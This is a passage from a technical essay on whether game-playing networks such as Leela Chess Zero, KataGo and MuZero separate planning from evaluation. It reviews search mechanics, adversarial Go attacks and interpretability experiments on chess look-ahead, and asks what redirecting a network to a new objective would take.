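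Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. For an agent without randomness, these can be bets between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose a perfect agent in the corridor would rather bet on three successes in a row than on a single failure, but would rather bet on a single failure than on four successes in a row. Then p³ > 1 − p and p⁴ < 1 − p, so *p* is between 0.68 and 0.72.

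All of these methods depend on giving the agent different goals and comparing what it does. Richens and colleagues note that several goals are needed to fully determine the transition function. They also prove that agents whose goals concern only the next state need no world model. Such an agent's choices may show which of two actions is more likely to work, but they put no limits on how likely either one is.

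Winning at chess and solving a Sokoban level are single goals that lie many moves ahead. The corridor shows that playing perfectly for one distant goal doesn't require an accurate transition model either. With the reward on square 0, the best policy is to go left from every square. The same policy is best in a corridor where steps succeed only half the time, and in one where a step right from square 2 ends the game with no reward, so no procedure could use the agent's moves to tell these corridors apart.

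Even for agents with many goals, the theorem doesn't show that planning and evaluation occupy separate places. A huge table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy its conditions, and no part of that table would hold the transition model on its own. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their result shows the policy contains a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Inferring a single shared model requires something like Wentworth's argument from compactness, which has some force here because the number of possible goals, and so the size of the table, grows extremely fast with *n*.

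The theorem is more useful for working out what redirecting a network requires. Suppose someone can edit a network so that it competently pursues any of a wide range of objectives. The network and the editing procedure together form an agent that takes goals as inputs, so under the theorem's conditions they must contain an accurate transition model. Either the network already had that model or the editor supplied it, for instance by writing in the route by hand.

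Strictly, neither game meets the conditions. Captured pieces don't come back and a box in a corner stays there, so some states can't be reached from others unless we count starting a new game as a move.

### Networks with one objective

Each network had one objective throughout training. The Leela engine always played to win, and every Sokoban level used the same reward rules. No training example had a different objective, so keeping the objective replaceable would not have directly improved either network's training performance. The Leela network's policy output could even match the search's move choices without the network representing the aim of winning anywhere.

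This is a good reason not to assume separation, but it doesn't rule separation out. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's follow-up, argued that agents face direct pressure to be general when they keep meeting situations they could not have memorized. Both networks keep meeting such situations. In Sokoban, for example, every new level has different walls. The rule for pushing boxes applies on every level and takes little room to store, so training on one objective could easily produce a general transition model.

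However, this training varies the positions but keeps the objective fixed. The rule that a box stuck in a non-target corner loses the level is just as general as the rule about pushing, and training rewards the network for learning both but gives it no reason to store them separately. A few weights that lower the score of any push into such a corner would implement both rules, and nobody could then change the judgement without also changing the prediction.

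The transition model might also be accurate only in some situations. Once a box is stuck, the level is lost, so accurate predictions of what happens next are less useful to the network. Someone who redirected it to park boxes against walls would need good predictions in these situations. Similarly, a chess network trained on strong play has learned from few games in which a player deliberately gives away piece after piece.

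Chess adds a difficulty that Sokoban lacks, because the result of a move depends on the opponent's reply, which depends on the opponent's goal. The Leela network learned from games in which both sides tried to win. Making it play to lose would require reversing the objective for its own moves while keeping it for the opponent's. If the same weights evaluate both, changing them to reverse the objective would also make the network predict the replies of an opponent trying to lose, and its plans would fail against an opponent trying to win.

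In Sokoban, by contrast, part of the objective varies. The four target squares are in different places on each level, and the network receives them in its input, so training rewards the DRC for planning toward whichever squares are marked. Changing which squares the network represents as targets might therefore be enough to make it send the boxes to four other squares. Keeping every box off the targets is a different form of objective, and the DRC was not trained on it. In chess, the nearest equivalent to the target squares is the enemy king, whose square also changes from position to position. A network might conceivably pursue another piece in the same way, but that would not help it to lose on purpose.

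## Programs built with a separate search

AlphaZero and the Leela engine run their search as ordinary code outside the network, so anyone can read and edit it. Because the planner's location is already known, these programs are a useful comparison for networks that plan internally.

### One cycle of the search

MCTS builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one and adding one position per cycle. For each move in the tree, the program stores how often it has visited the move (N), the average result of those visits (Q), and the move's prior (P), which is the probability that the network's policy output gave it. A cycle has four steps:

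1. Selection. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it comes to a move it has not tried.
2. Expansion. It adds the position after that move to the tree. The rules of chess determine this position exactly.
3. Evaluation. The network runs once on the new position. Its policy output supplies priors for the next moves, and its value output estimates the result. If the game is over, the rules supply the result instead.
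4. Backup. The program adds the result to the average of every move on the path, reversing its sign at every other level, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

After a set number of cycles, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

The score in the first step comes from a formula called PUCT:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high prior or few visits. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give c as 1.25 plus a logarithm that stays close to zero for the first thousand visits or so. Those constants belong to MuZero, a later program that inherited this mechanism from AlphaZero. With them, a position after 100 visits might look like this:

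| Move | Prior | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 64 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.30 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 6 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The next cycle goes to move C, although A has the better average. If the new position's value is −0.20, C's average falls to 0.10 and the search returns to A.

The objective affects the evaluation step of this cycle. It also affects selection, because the priors come from earlier searches for wins, and slightly affects the backup, because reversing the sign assumes that the opponent wants the opposite result. The rules, the counting of visits and the averaging would be the same for any objective.

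If every move has the same Q, the scores balance when the visits are roughly proportional to the priors. So with a constant in place of the evaluation, the engine would play the move with the highest prior from the policy output, however long it searched.

### An engine that keeps its pawns

The debate over Wentworth's proposal included the example of a chess engine that maximizes the largest number of pawns it ever holds. Taken literally, this goal is trivial because pawns never return to the board. The most the engine will hold from now on is the number it has now, so every move is equally good. Scoring each game by the number of the engine's own pawns left at the end, divided by eight, makes it a real problem.

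If someone changes how finished games are scored, the search loop still runs as before. But few lines in the tree reach the end of a game, and for the rest the engine relies on the value output, which still estimates the chance of winning. A position with two extra queens and no pawns gets a very high estimate, even though the new scoring makes it worth nothing. Endgame tables, which list the correct result of every position with only a few pieces, also use the old scoring, so someone would have to compute new ones.

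Even with a perfect evaluation for the new objective, the old priors would still slow the search. Suppose the engine has four pawns, one of them a step from promotion. Promoting it leaves three pawns, for a score of 0.375, while any of five quiet moves keeps all four, for a score of 0.5. A network trained to win might give the promotion a prior of 95% and each quiet move 1%. If the engine counts an untried move's Q as zero, the formula sends about 1,000 visits to the promotion before it tries any quiet move. With equal priors, it would send five visits. If a plan needs two such unlikely moves before it shows any benefit, the search needs something like 100,000 visits, because only about 1% of them pass through the first move.

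Making all the priors equal removes this bias but also the guidance. In a position with 30 legal moves on each turn, there are 810,000 ways to play two moves for each side. It is more practical to retrain the network on games scored by pawns. The rules, the search loop and the training program could be reused, because people wrote them without assuming a particular way of scoring games. On the scale of separation described earlier, the engine has separate places and selective change, but it needs new training or far more search to be redirected competently.

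In the Leela network, the same weights may evaluate both players' aims. This is much less of a problem in a program with a separate search, because a programmer can give the opponent's turns a different rule if the opponent is playing to win instead of trying to remove pawns. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did something similar for Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). They wanted to beat one particular program, so their search used that program's network to choose the opponent's moves.

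### Draw scores and contempt in the Leela engine

The Leela engine has settings that change its goal without retraining the network. The simplest is the draw score, which is normally 0, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1. In Armageddon chess, Black wins if the game is drawn, so White should count a draw as −1.

Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a sample output of 39.5% wins, 32.4% draws and 28.1% losses. A move with these probabilities is worth 0.395 − 0.281 = 0.114 under normal scoring and 0.395 − 0.324 − 0.281 = −0.210 under Armageddon scoring, which counts a draw as a loss. A riskier move with 45% wins, 15% draws and 40% losses would be worth 0.05 and −0.10 respectively, so the engine should prefer the first move in a normal game and the second in an Armageddon game.

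This is a real change of objective, and it is possible because the value output has a separate entry for each of the three results. The same method could set the engine to play for a loss, although the estimates would still come from games in which both sides tried to win. It can't set the pawn objective, because the output has no entry for pawns.

The draw score did less than the developers hoped. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023), it had little effect on the engine's choice of openings, and between strong engines White's chances of winning from the starting position were too low for good Armageddon results. As an alternative, the project also tried a test run that trained only on Armageddon games.

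Version 0.30 added a setting called contempt. The user enters the difference in rating between the players, and the engine rescales the chances of a win, draw and loss to match. In chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler's example, in *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler*, White faces an opponent rated 400 points lower, and the engine looks for sharper openings. Contempt changes the forecast of who will win, but it is not quite a new objective, because a win is still worth 1.

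Leela Chess Zero's developers warn that contempt does not change the policy output, so users should search at least 10,000 nodes (positions in the tree). The PUCT formula shows why. With MuZero's constants, an untried move with a prior of 0.1% has a bonus of about 0.01 after 100 visits to the position and about 0.17 after 10,000. A short search would therefore hardly explore a move that only contempt favours. The developers also tried contempt in games that the engine started with pieces missing. It played reasonably without a rook and a knight, but poorly without certain bishops.

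### How far more search corrects a wrong evaluation

More search can overcome a bad prior if the evaluation is right, and it often is. Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles where the Leela network computes the right move internally but outputs a different one, and found that the value output was still higher for the right move in 97% of cases. A wrong evaluation is harder to overcome, as attacks on KataGo have shown. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a network with MCTS much as AlphaZero does.

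Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program that loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. The original attacker then stopped winning, but it became effective again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack on later networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, and *Beyond the Board*, from the research organization FAR.AI, adds a result with more search. In each case the researchers had trained an attacker against that network or a closely related one.

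| KataGo network | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, before retraining | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, before retraining | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
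| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |

With 4,096 visits, the 2022 network is already much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97% of games against it. Increasing the search about 2,400 times, to ten million visits, lowered the attacker's win rate only to 72%, measured over just 50 games. That much search takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The search applies the rules exactly, so it would find the capture if it ran long enough. But it mostly follows lines that the policy output rates highly, and it scores the ends of those lines with the same mistaken value output.

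Search has helped more against some of the later attacks. Tseng and colleagues put one network through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which a new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% against the same network at 65,536 visits. Switching to a transformer did not remove the weakness, and that version lost 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. In August 2026 the champion Ke Jie was still telling livestream viewers that people can beat the best Go programs by playing in this strange way, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

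KataGo's evaluation is excellent except in rare positions that an opponent has deliberately sought out, where it fails. If someone gave KataGo a very different objective but kept its old value output, the evaluation would be wrong in ordinary positions too. I therefore expect that redirecting such a program through more search alone would take a lot of compute and be unreliable.

### Planners that learn their own rules

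AlphaZero, the Leela engine and KataGo are given the rules of their games. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), runs the same kind of search on a learned transition model. One part of its network turns the current position into a list of numbers called the hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and a reward. A third part produces a policy and a value from any hidden state. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and policies with their targets, but never compares a hidden state with the real next position.

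The model therefore has to be right only about what affects those predictions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) made this idea precise in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, the Bellman update is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with v in place of V, averaged over the policy's actions instead of maximized. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same updates for every policy and function in the set.

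A value-equivalent model can be wrong about where actions lead. Suppose both ends of the five-square corridor carry a reward of 1, so that squares 1 and 3 are each worth 1, and a model wrongly predicts that a step right from square 2 leads to square 1. The predicted value of that step is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is correct, so the mistake does no harm. But if the reward at square 0 is then removed, the agent has no reason to step right, because the model contains no route from square 2 to square 4. Similarly, a MuZero trained to win at chess might not keep track of pawns that no longer affect the result, and then it could not plan to keep them.

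Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only the true model is left. If the rewards are known, a transition table for five states and two actions has 40 free numbers. With policies that cover both actions, two independent functions leave at most 30 free, and five leave none. This is consistent with the theorem about agents with many goals, which also needed variety to determine the transitions. *VPFlow* (2026) extends the principle to agents that take a goal as input, and treats two predicted states as equivalent only relative to a particular goal.

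In experiments by Grimm and colleagues, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained to predict the next state, especially when the models had little capacity. This is a reason to doubt that planning and evaluation can be separated in networks generally, because a network with limited capacity can play better if its transition model leaves out whatever its objective doesn't need.

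MuZero's model is also less reliable for unfamiliar behaviour. Jinke He and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the video game Breakout, then compared the rewards that the model predicted for every short sequence of actions with the real ones. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error. They also had the agents search with equal priors for all actions, and estimate the value of the state at the end of each line by random play instead of the value output. This worked to some extent in the easiest task, balancing a pole, but failed completely in the other two. The learned prior had been keeping the search among actions that the model predicted well, whereas a new objective would often require actions that it predicts badly.

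A perfect transition model does not solve this. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave trained MuZero agents the real simulator and replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, five steps of this search are enough to try each action once and take the one with the highest value, yet the agent did much worse than if it had just followed its policy output. The value output had been trained mostly on sensible moves and was apparently unreliable for the others.

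Hamrick and colleagues also tested how much planning helps in new surroundings. Across their tasks, full MuZero scored only 7.4 percentage points higher than agents that did not search when tested, because most of the benefit of search came during training. They then trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but performance dropped sharply beyond that. Searching with the real simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what training directly on the new mazes would have achieved. The objective was the same in every maze.

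## Causal experiments on look-ahead in the Leela chess network

When the Leela network plays alone, there is no search code to read, so researchers have to infer how it chooses a move by changing its activations and measuring the effect on its output. Jenner and colleagues did this for positions where the best move depends on what the player can do a turn later. They found that the network relies heavily on information about that later move, although critics doubt that this amounts to search.

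### Selecting the puzzles

Look-ahead should be easiest to detect where simple heuristics fail. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess. Each puzzle has a single winning first move and comes with its principal variation, the best line of play for both sides. The researchers number both sides' moves in one sequence, so the player makes the 1st and 3rd moves and the opponent makes the 2nd.

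To find the hard puzzles, they used a much weaker network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- Little Demon 2 gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- The Leela network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious continuation to look for.

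About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5%. They are unusual chess positions. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent takes a piece the player has sacrificed. The effects are weaker in the other 17% of the selected puzzles, and Jenner's impression was that the mechanisms are much less common in random positions. The second condition also limits the set to lines that the network favors. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the tests on puzzles that the network gets wrong.

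To make the altered positions for activation patching, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the candidates that reduced the Leela network's probability for the right move to below 10% but lowered Little Demon 2's log-odds for it by no more than 0.2. They dropped any that made the player's position much better, since these usually offered another excellent move, such as capturing a queen. From the rest, they chose the one that changed Little Demon 2's output least.

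### A knight sacrifice, square by square

In the main example, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h7 pawn, which opens the h-file. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. The altered copy instead has a piece on h6 that blocks the rook's line to the king, so the rook no longer gives mate and White would lose the knight for nothing.

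Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. In early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, as expected, because the inputs differ only there. In late layers, the most important square was g6, since the policy output scores the knight move from the vectors for its origin and destination. In the middle layers, it was h4, an empty square that no piece moves to until White's second turn.

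The same pattern holds on average across the whole set of puzzles. Patching the landing square of the 3rd move in layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the right move by 1.88, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 13%. As a demanding comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the landing squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. These maxima averaged 0.55, which would reduce a probability of 50% to about 37%.

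The effect on individual puzzles varied a lot around the average. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed no effect, while in others a small intervention often reduced the right move's probability from 50% or 60% to around 10%. He guessed that the network always looks ahead to some extent, but can sometimes find the move with heuristics alone.

The opponent's move had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply should not make the network rate its own first move lower.

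### The heads that carry the information

If the network stores information about the rook's mate at h4, an attention head has to move it to g6 before it can affect the knight's move. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 heads in turn, and patching L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12) had by far the largest average effect.

In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of L12H12's 4,096 attention weights was the one carrying information from the 3rd move's landing square to the 1st move's (h4 to g6 in the example). Setting this weight to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move, the other weights together mattered more. L12H12 seems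 to carry this information mainly in sacrifices.

Other heads connect squares that a particular type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues inspected the heads' attention weights and found 22 of these for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly through the 15 layers. They call these piece-movement heads and propose that the network uses them, among other things, to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet.

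"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested whether Leela uses the attention heads for a particular type of piece to work out the consequences of the 3rd move. The experiment blocked the information leaving that move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. For a rook going from d4 to h4, this meant zeroing the weights that lead out of h4 in every rook head, except the link back to d4, so that the network could still represent the rook move itself. The test included only puzzles whose line continues beyond the 3rd move, so that there were consequences to work out. The log-odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

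The probe came out of the work on L12H12. An attention head decides where to take information from partly by comparing the vectors for pairs of squares, and the probe makes the same kind of comparison. For each candidate square *y*, it computes

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h₁)

where h_y is the vector for square *y*, h₁ is the vector for the landing square of the first move, and U and V are learned tables of 32 by 768 numbers. The square with the highest score is the probe's answer for where the 3rd move lands. On puzzles that Jenner and colleagues had kept out of its training, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, while an identical probe trained on a network with random weights managed 15%. The comparison matters here because U and V contain about 49,000 weights, far more than the Sokoban probes.

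The probe did not give Jenner and his colleagues a way to steer the network. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often spoiled the network's play, but random changes could do about as much damage. They also had not shown that adding a vector from the probe could make the network choose a specific different move.

### Longer lines and other kinds of puzzle

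In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz extended the experiments to lines of five and seven moves and sorted the puzzles by type. Each type's label numbers the landing squares in the order they first appear. The knight sacrifice is a 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on a different square. The prefix M marks a line that ends in checkmate, and N marks one that doesn't.

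The results for three-move puzzles differ considerably between types:

| Type | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's square | Most important heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures on the first square, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strong | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | None stands out |
| 122 | The player captures the piece that has just moved | Weak | None stands out |
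| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Not separable from the 1st move | L11H10 and L11H13 |

The effects in five-move puzzles follow a similar order. Patching the 5th move's square has a strong effect in type 11223, where the opponent captures on the player's landing square twice. The effect is moderate in 11234 and almost absent in 11233, where the player's last move is a recapture. Cruz concludes that the network uses similar mechanisms for the 3rd and 5th moves, and that these respond to the pattern of captures rather than to how far ahead the move is. A few types, such as 12334, don't fit this account.

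The 7th move appears to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching its square has a small but measurable effect in most of the puzzle types Cruz tested, and in type 1123456 a probe for it does only slightly better than one on a random network. Probes can also predict the opponent's 2nd and 4th moves, even though patching those squares has no significant direct effect when they differ from the player's squares. The network therefore has information about the opponent's replies, but Cruz could not tell how it uses it.

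L12H12 is also active in the longer lines. In type 11223, it carries information from the 5th move's square to the squares of the 3rd and 1st moves within one layer. A conventional search would use the 5th move to judge the 3rd, and then use the 3rd to judge the 1st. The network may do something like this elsewhere, but L12H12 apparently lets it skip the intermediate step.

A second head, L12H17, matters in some five-move puzzles where L12H12 hardly does, including types 11222 and 12223. It also carries information from the 3rd move's square to the 1st move's square.

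### Two lines at once

All of these experiments follow a single line of play. To test whether the network considers alternative lines, Cruz searched about 4 million Lichess puzzles for positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and each move that followed at least 70%. The two lines also had to use different squares, and the best line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 puzzles qualified.

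Patching the landing square of B's first move consistently raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move as well. L12H12 handled the two lines separately, carrying information from each line's third move to the first move of the same line. The effects were fairly small, and each group of puzzles Cruz reports contains between 36 and 111 positions.

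This is good evidence that the network represents the continuations of two different first moves during a single pass, but weaker evidence that it compares them. The policy output turns scores into probabilities that must add up to 100%, so lowering one move's score raises the probabilities of the others. Suppose A and B start with 45% each and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and changes nothing else, A rises to about 63%. This result requires no comparison beyond the conversion to probabilities, which happens after each move has its score.

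Jenner described to Filan a small, unpublished experiment that comes closer to showing that the network compares lines. The team used a few puzzles in which two different first moves both led to checkmate. The network's evaluation of the position stayed high when they disrupted its representation of one move, but when they disrupted both, the evaluation dropped by more than the sum of the separate effects. This is how the network should behave if it takes the better of two lines, as the maximum in the Bellman equation does. However, the team didn't find a way to test this across many puzzles.

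### Movement and its consequences

The piece-movement heads are the best candidate in these studies for a part of the planner that doesn't depend on the objective, since pieces move the same way whatever the player wants. Someone who redirected the network toward a different objective could presumably keep these heads unchanged.

However, the network did not have to learn all of this geometry in training. Jenner and colleagues explain that it receives 64 binary numbers for every square, marking the other squares that some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The designers therefore supplied part of the transition model, though the network still has to learn which of these connections belong to which piece and when to use them.

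The heads are also not a complete transition model, which would have to account for captured pieces disappearing and lines opening. In the knight sacrifice, the rook can give mate only because the pawn has already left h7. The piece-movement experiments show that the network uses connections shaped like rook moves, but they don't show how it represents the board after the pawn has left.

Jenner and colleagues identified the piece-movement heads by their attention weights, which determine the squares that information travels between. A separate set of weights determines what that information is. A rook head could carry the fact that a rook on h4 would attack h8, or something closer to "this is a good square for a rook". Blocking the head would harm the network's play in either case, but only the fact about the attack would be equally useful for a new objective.

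Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied BT4, a newer and larger Leela network that also has 15 layers. They trained simplified replacements for its layers, which split the computation into thousands of features that people can often name. One feature marks the squares that an opponent's rook defends along its row. In one position, White can checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen because Black's rook does not defend that square. When Lin and colleagues copied the rook feature onto h7, the probability that BT4 assigned to the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, and several features representing an attack on h7 disappeared.

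Lin and colleagues changed what the network represents about the board, and its preference changed in a sensible way. This is half of the test for selective change. They did not try the other half, which is to change the preference while the features for defended squares stay accurate.

They also traced the same knight sacrifice in BT4, a different network that handles the puzzle in a similar way. Features for the pawn's defence of g6 were active together with a group of features for a rook attack at h4, and later features passed the information about the rook back to g6.

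However, heads concerned with movement are not always neutral. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) mentions work by Litman on a head in another chess network, Maia-3, that suppresses "aimless" knight moves. Whether a move is aimless depends on what the player wants, so that head combines movement with judgement. Monroe and colleagues describe a head in their own network whose geometric part covers many kinds of piece movement early in the game and mostly king movement later. That could reflect which pieces remain, but it shows that even the geometric part of a head can vary with the position.

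### Checkmate and the relay heads

The results for attention heads L12H12 and L12H17 are evidence against a clean separation between planning and evaluation. When Cruz divided the 112 puzzles by outcome, zeroing L12H12's link from the 3rd move to the 1st did more damage if the line ended in checkmate. In five-move puzzles, L12H17 mattered more when the line did not end in checkmate. The network seems to use different heads for different outcomes, whereas a general-purpose planner could use the same heads for every line and judge the outcome afterwards.

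L12H12 might instead pass on only the information that a line ends in checkmate, with later layers treating that outcome as good. Checkmate is the aim of the game, but it is also a position in which the king is in check and has no escape. A player who wanted to lose would also need to recognise mating moves in order to avoid them. If so, someone could change the network's goal after layer 12 without changing the information L12H12 relays.

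One of Cruz's observations bears on whether the relay depends on the network's preferences. In a handmade puzzle with two ways to force mate in two, the network chose neither, and L12H12 attended only weakly to the mating squares. When Cruz altered the position to discourage the rook moves, the network preferred the mates, and L12H12 attended to their squares much more strongly. Both versions contained the mates, so a head that only carries information about them should have changed little. But the alteration may have affected the head in some other way, and in other puzzles L12H12 attended mainly to the squares of a mating line that was not the network's first choice. These observations don't settle the question.

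Experiments on lines that the network rates poorly would be more informative. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the future move is always one that the network would play and that is good for the player, and in Cruz's two-branch puzzles the network rates both first moves highly. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the network works out the consequences of moves in general or only of moves that already look promising. To plan to lose, the network would need to work out the consequences of moves that it now rates poorly.

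### Looking for the evaluation

Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz located an evaluation of the lines that the network considers. Jenner and colleagues did repeat their experiments on the value output, which estimates the chance of winning, and got similar results. Disrupting L12H12 lowered the log-odds of a win by 0.49, and another head, L14H3, was very important for the value output. The policy and value outputs evidently use the same look-ahead. L14H3 comes after the relay in L12H12, so it might help turn information about future moves into a judgement of the position, but Jenner and colleagues did not examine what information it carries.

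In BT4, Lin and colleagues found features in the last layer that become active all over the board when the position is clearly winning, and others that do so when it is clearly losing. The movement features they list are in earlier layers. This is only weak evidence that planning and evaluation happen in separate places, because the list is a selection and the value features describe the whole position, not how the network compared one line of play with another.

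Lin and colleagues also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in each position. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by 7% on average, meaning the two moves shared about 13. Random sets of features would share fewer than one. The network seems to compute the scores of different moves largely in parallel. The comparison gives no sign of a single component that chooses among finished plans, but it doesn't rule out a common evaluation, since a transformer applies the same weights at every square and could evaluate several lines in the same way at different places on the board.

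The position with the mate on h7 is harder to reconcile with an explicit objective. BT4 gave the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, and a pawn capture 35.8%. When Lin and colleagues removed White's pawn on g2, which plays no apparent part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects this pawn had nearly the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence. A planner that checked the result of each move against the goal of checkmate would choose the mate with or without the pawn. This position is an exception, since BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, but here the network apparently weighed an immediate win against general safety.

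None of these studies tried to change the objective. In a post about his work with colleagues, Jenner considered it "quite unlikely" that the Leela network contains a retargetable search, and noted that the network could search without representing the aim of winning anywhere. He also wrote that their results would not have shown whether the network is trying to win or pursuing another objective that usually goes along with winning, though he was reasonably optimistic that much more work on this network could reveal which.

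## Behavioural tests and controls that question the chess findings

Jenner's doubt about a retargetable search leads to a more basic dispute over how much the Leela network looks ahead. If most of its strength comes from many shortcuts, each tuned to winning, there may be no general planner to redirect, and a new objective would require new shortcuts. The critics mostly accept the measurements from the patching experiments but disagree about what they imply.

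### Patterns several moves long

In the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, the LessWrong user p.b. proposed an alternative explanation: the network may have learned to recognise tactical patterns that span several moves, without working through the moves. For example, it could first learn that the knight sacrifice on g6 is often good when the enemy king is on h8 and can't escape to g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

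The choice of move in a network like this would still depend on whether h4 is available, so patching that square would impair the choice just as it does in the experiments. p.b. therefore argued that these methods cannot distinguish patterns from look-ahead, even in principle. The two explanations predict different behaviour in unfamiliar cases. A network that steps through the moves would detect the bishop's block even if no training game had contained it, whereas a network that relies on patterns would miss it.

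Jenner replied that there is a continuum between a list of unrelated patterns and a general algorithm. A network could learn about the block only for a rook mate on h4, for rook mates anywhere on the h-file, or for all rook mates, and each step brings it closer to a general algorithm. He placed the Leela network somewhere in the middle, and cited the attention heads as evidence that it uses the same mechanisms in many different positions. This is a good argument against the idea that the network learned only a long list of unrelated patterns. But *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* found that the look-ahead varies a lot with the type of position, so the shared mechanisms are not fully general either.

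p.b. also suggested an experiment. Someone would train a network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate, but leave one tactical motif out of the examples for mate prediction. A network that looks ahead should still predict those mates, because it can find the moves and examine the final position. Jenner expected a network to pass if the motif was narrow, and was less sure about a broad one such as all back-rank mates. He thought success would be more likely the more computation the two outputs shared, so a pass might only show that they use the same features.

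### Composed chess problems

In September 2024, p.b. tested the Leela network by comparing its choice of move with its value output. If the network chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, its value output should show a near-certain win. If it chooses the move because the move looks right, the value could be much lower.

The test used chess compositions, which people design to be hard to guess and look unlike positions from ordinary games. p.b. collected 193,704 of them from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition, and had 54,424 left after removing problems with invented rules and checking the solutions with Stockfish. In many of these, White is winning anyway and only has to find the fastest mate, which the Leela network was never trained to do. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274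 mates in fewer than ten moves.

The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, far better than chance. But the other results did not look like those of a player who calculates:

- It solved deeper mates more often than shallow ones.
- When it chose the right move, its estimated chance of winning averaged about 40%, however deep the mate was. When it chose wrongly, the average was about 30%.
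- When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to roughly zero, even in problems that the network solved.

The depth result is the weakest of these. p.b. suggested that short mates have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves where the surprise could go. If so, short mates would be harder for this network whether or not it looks ahead.

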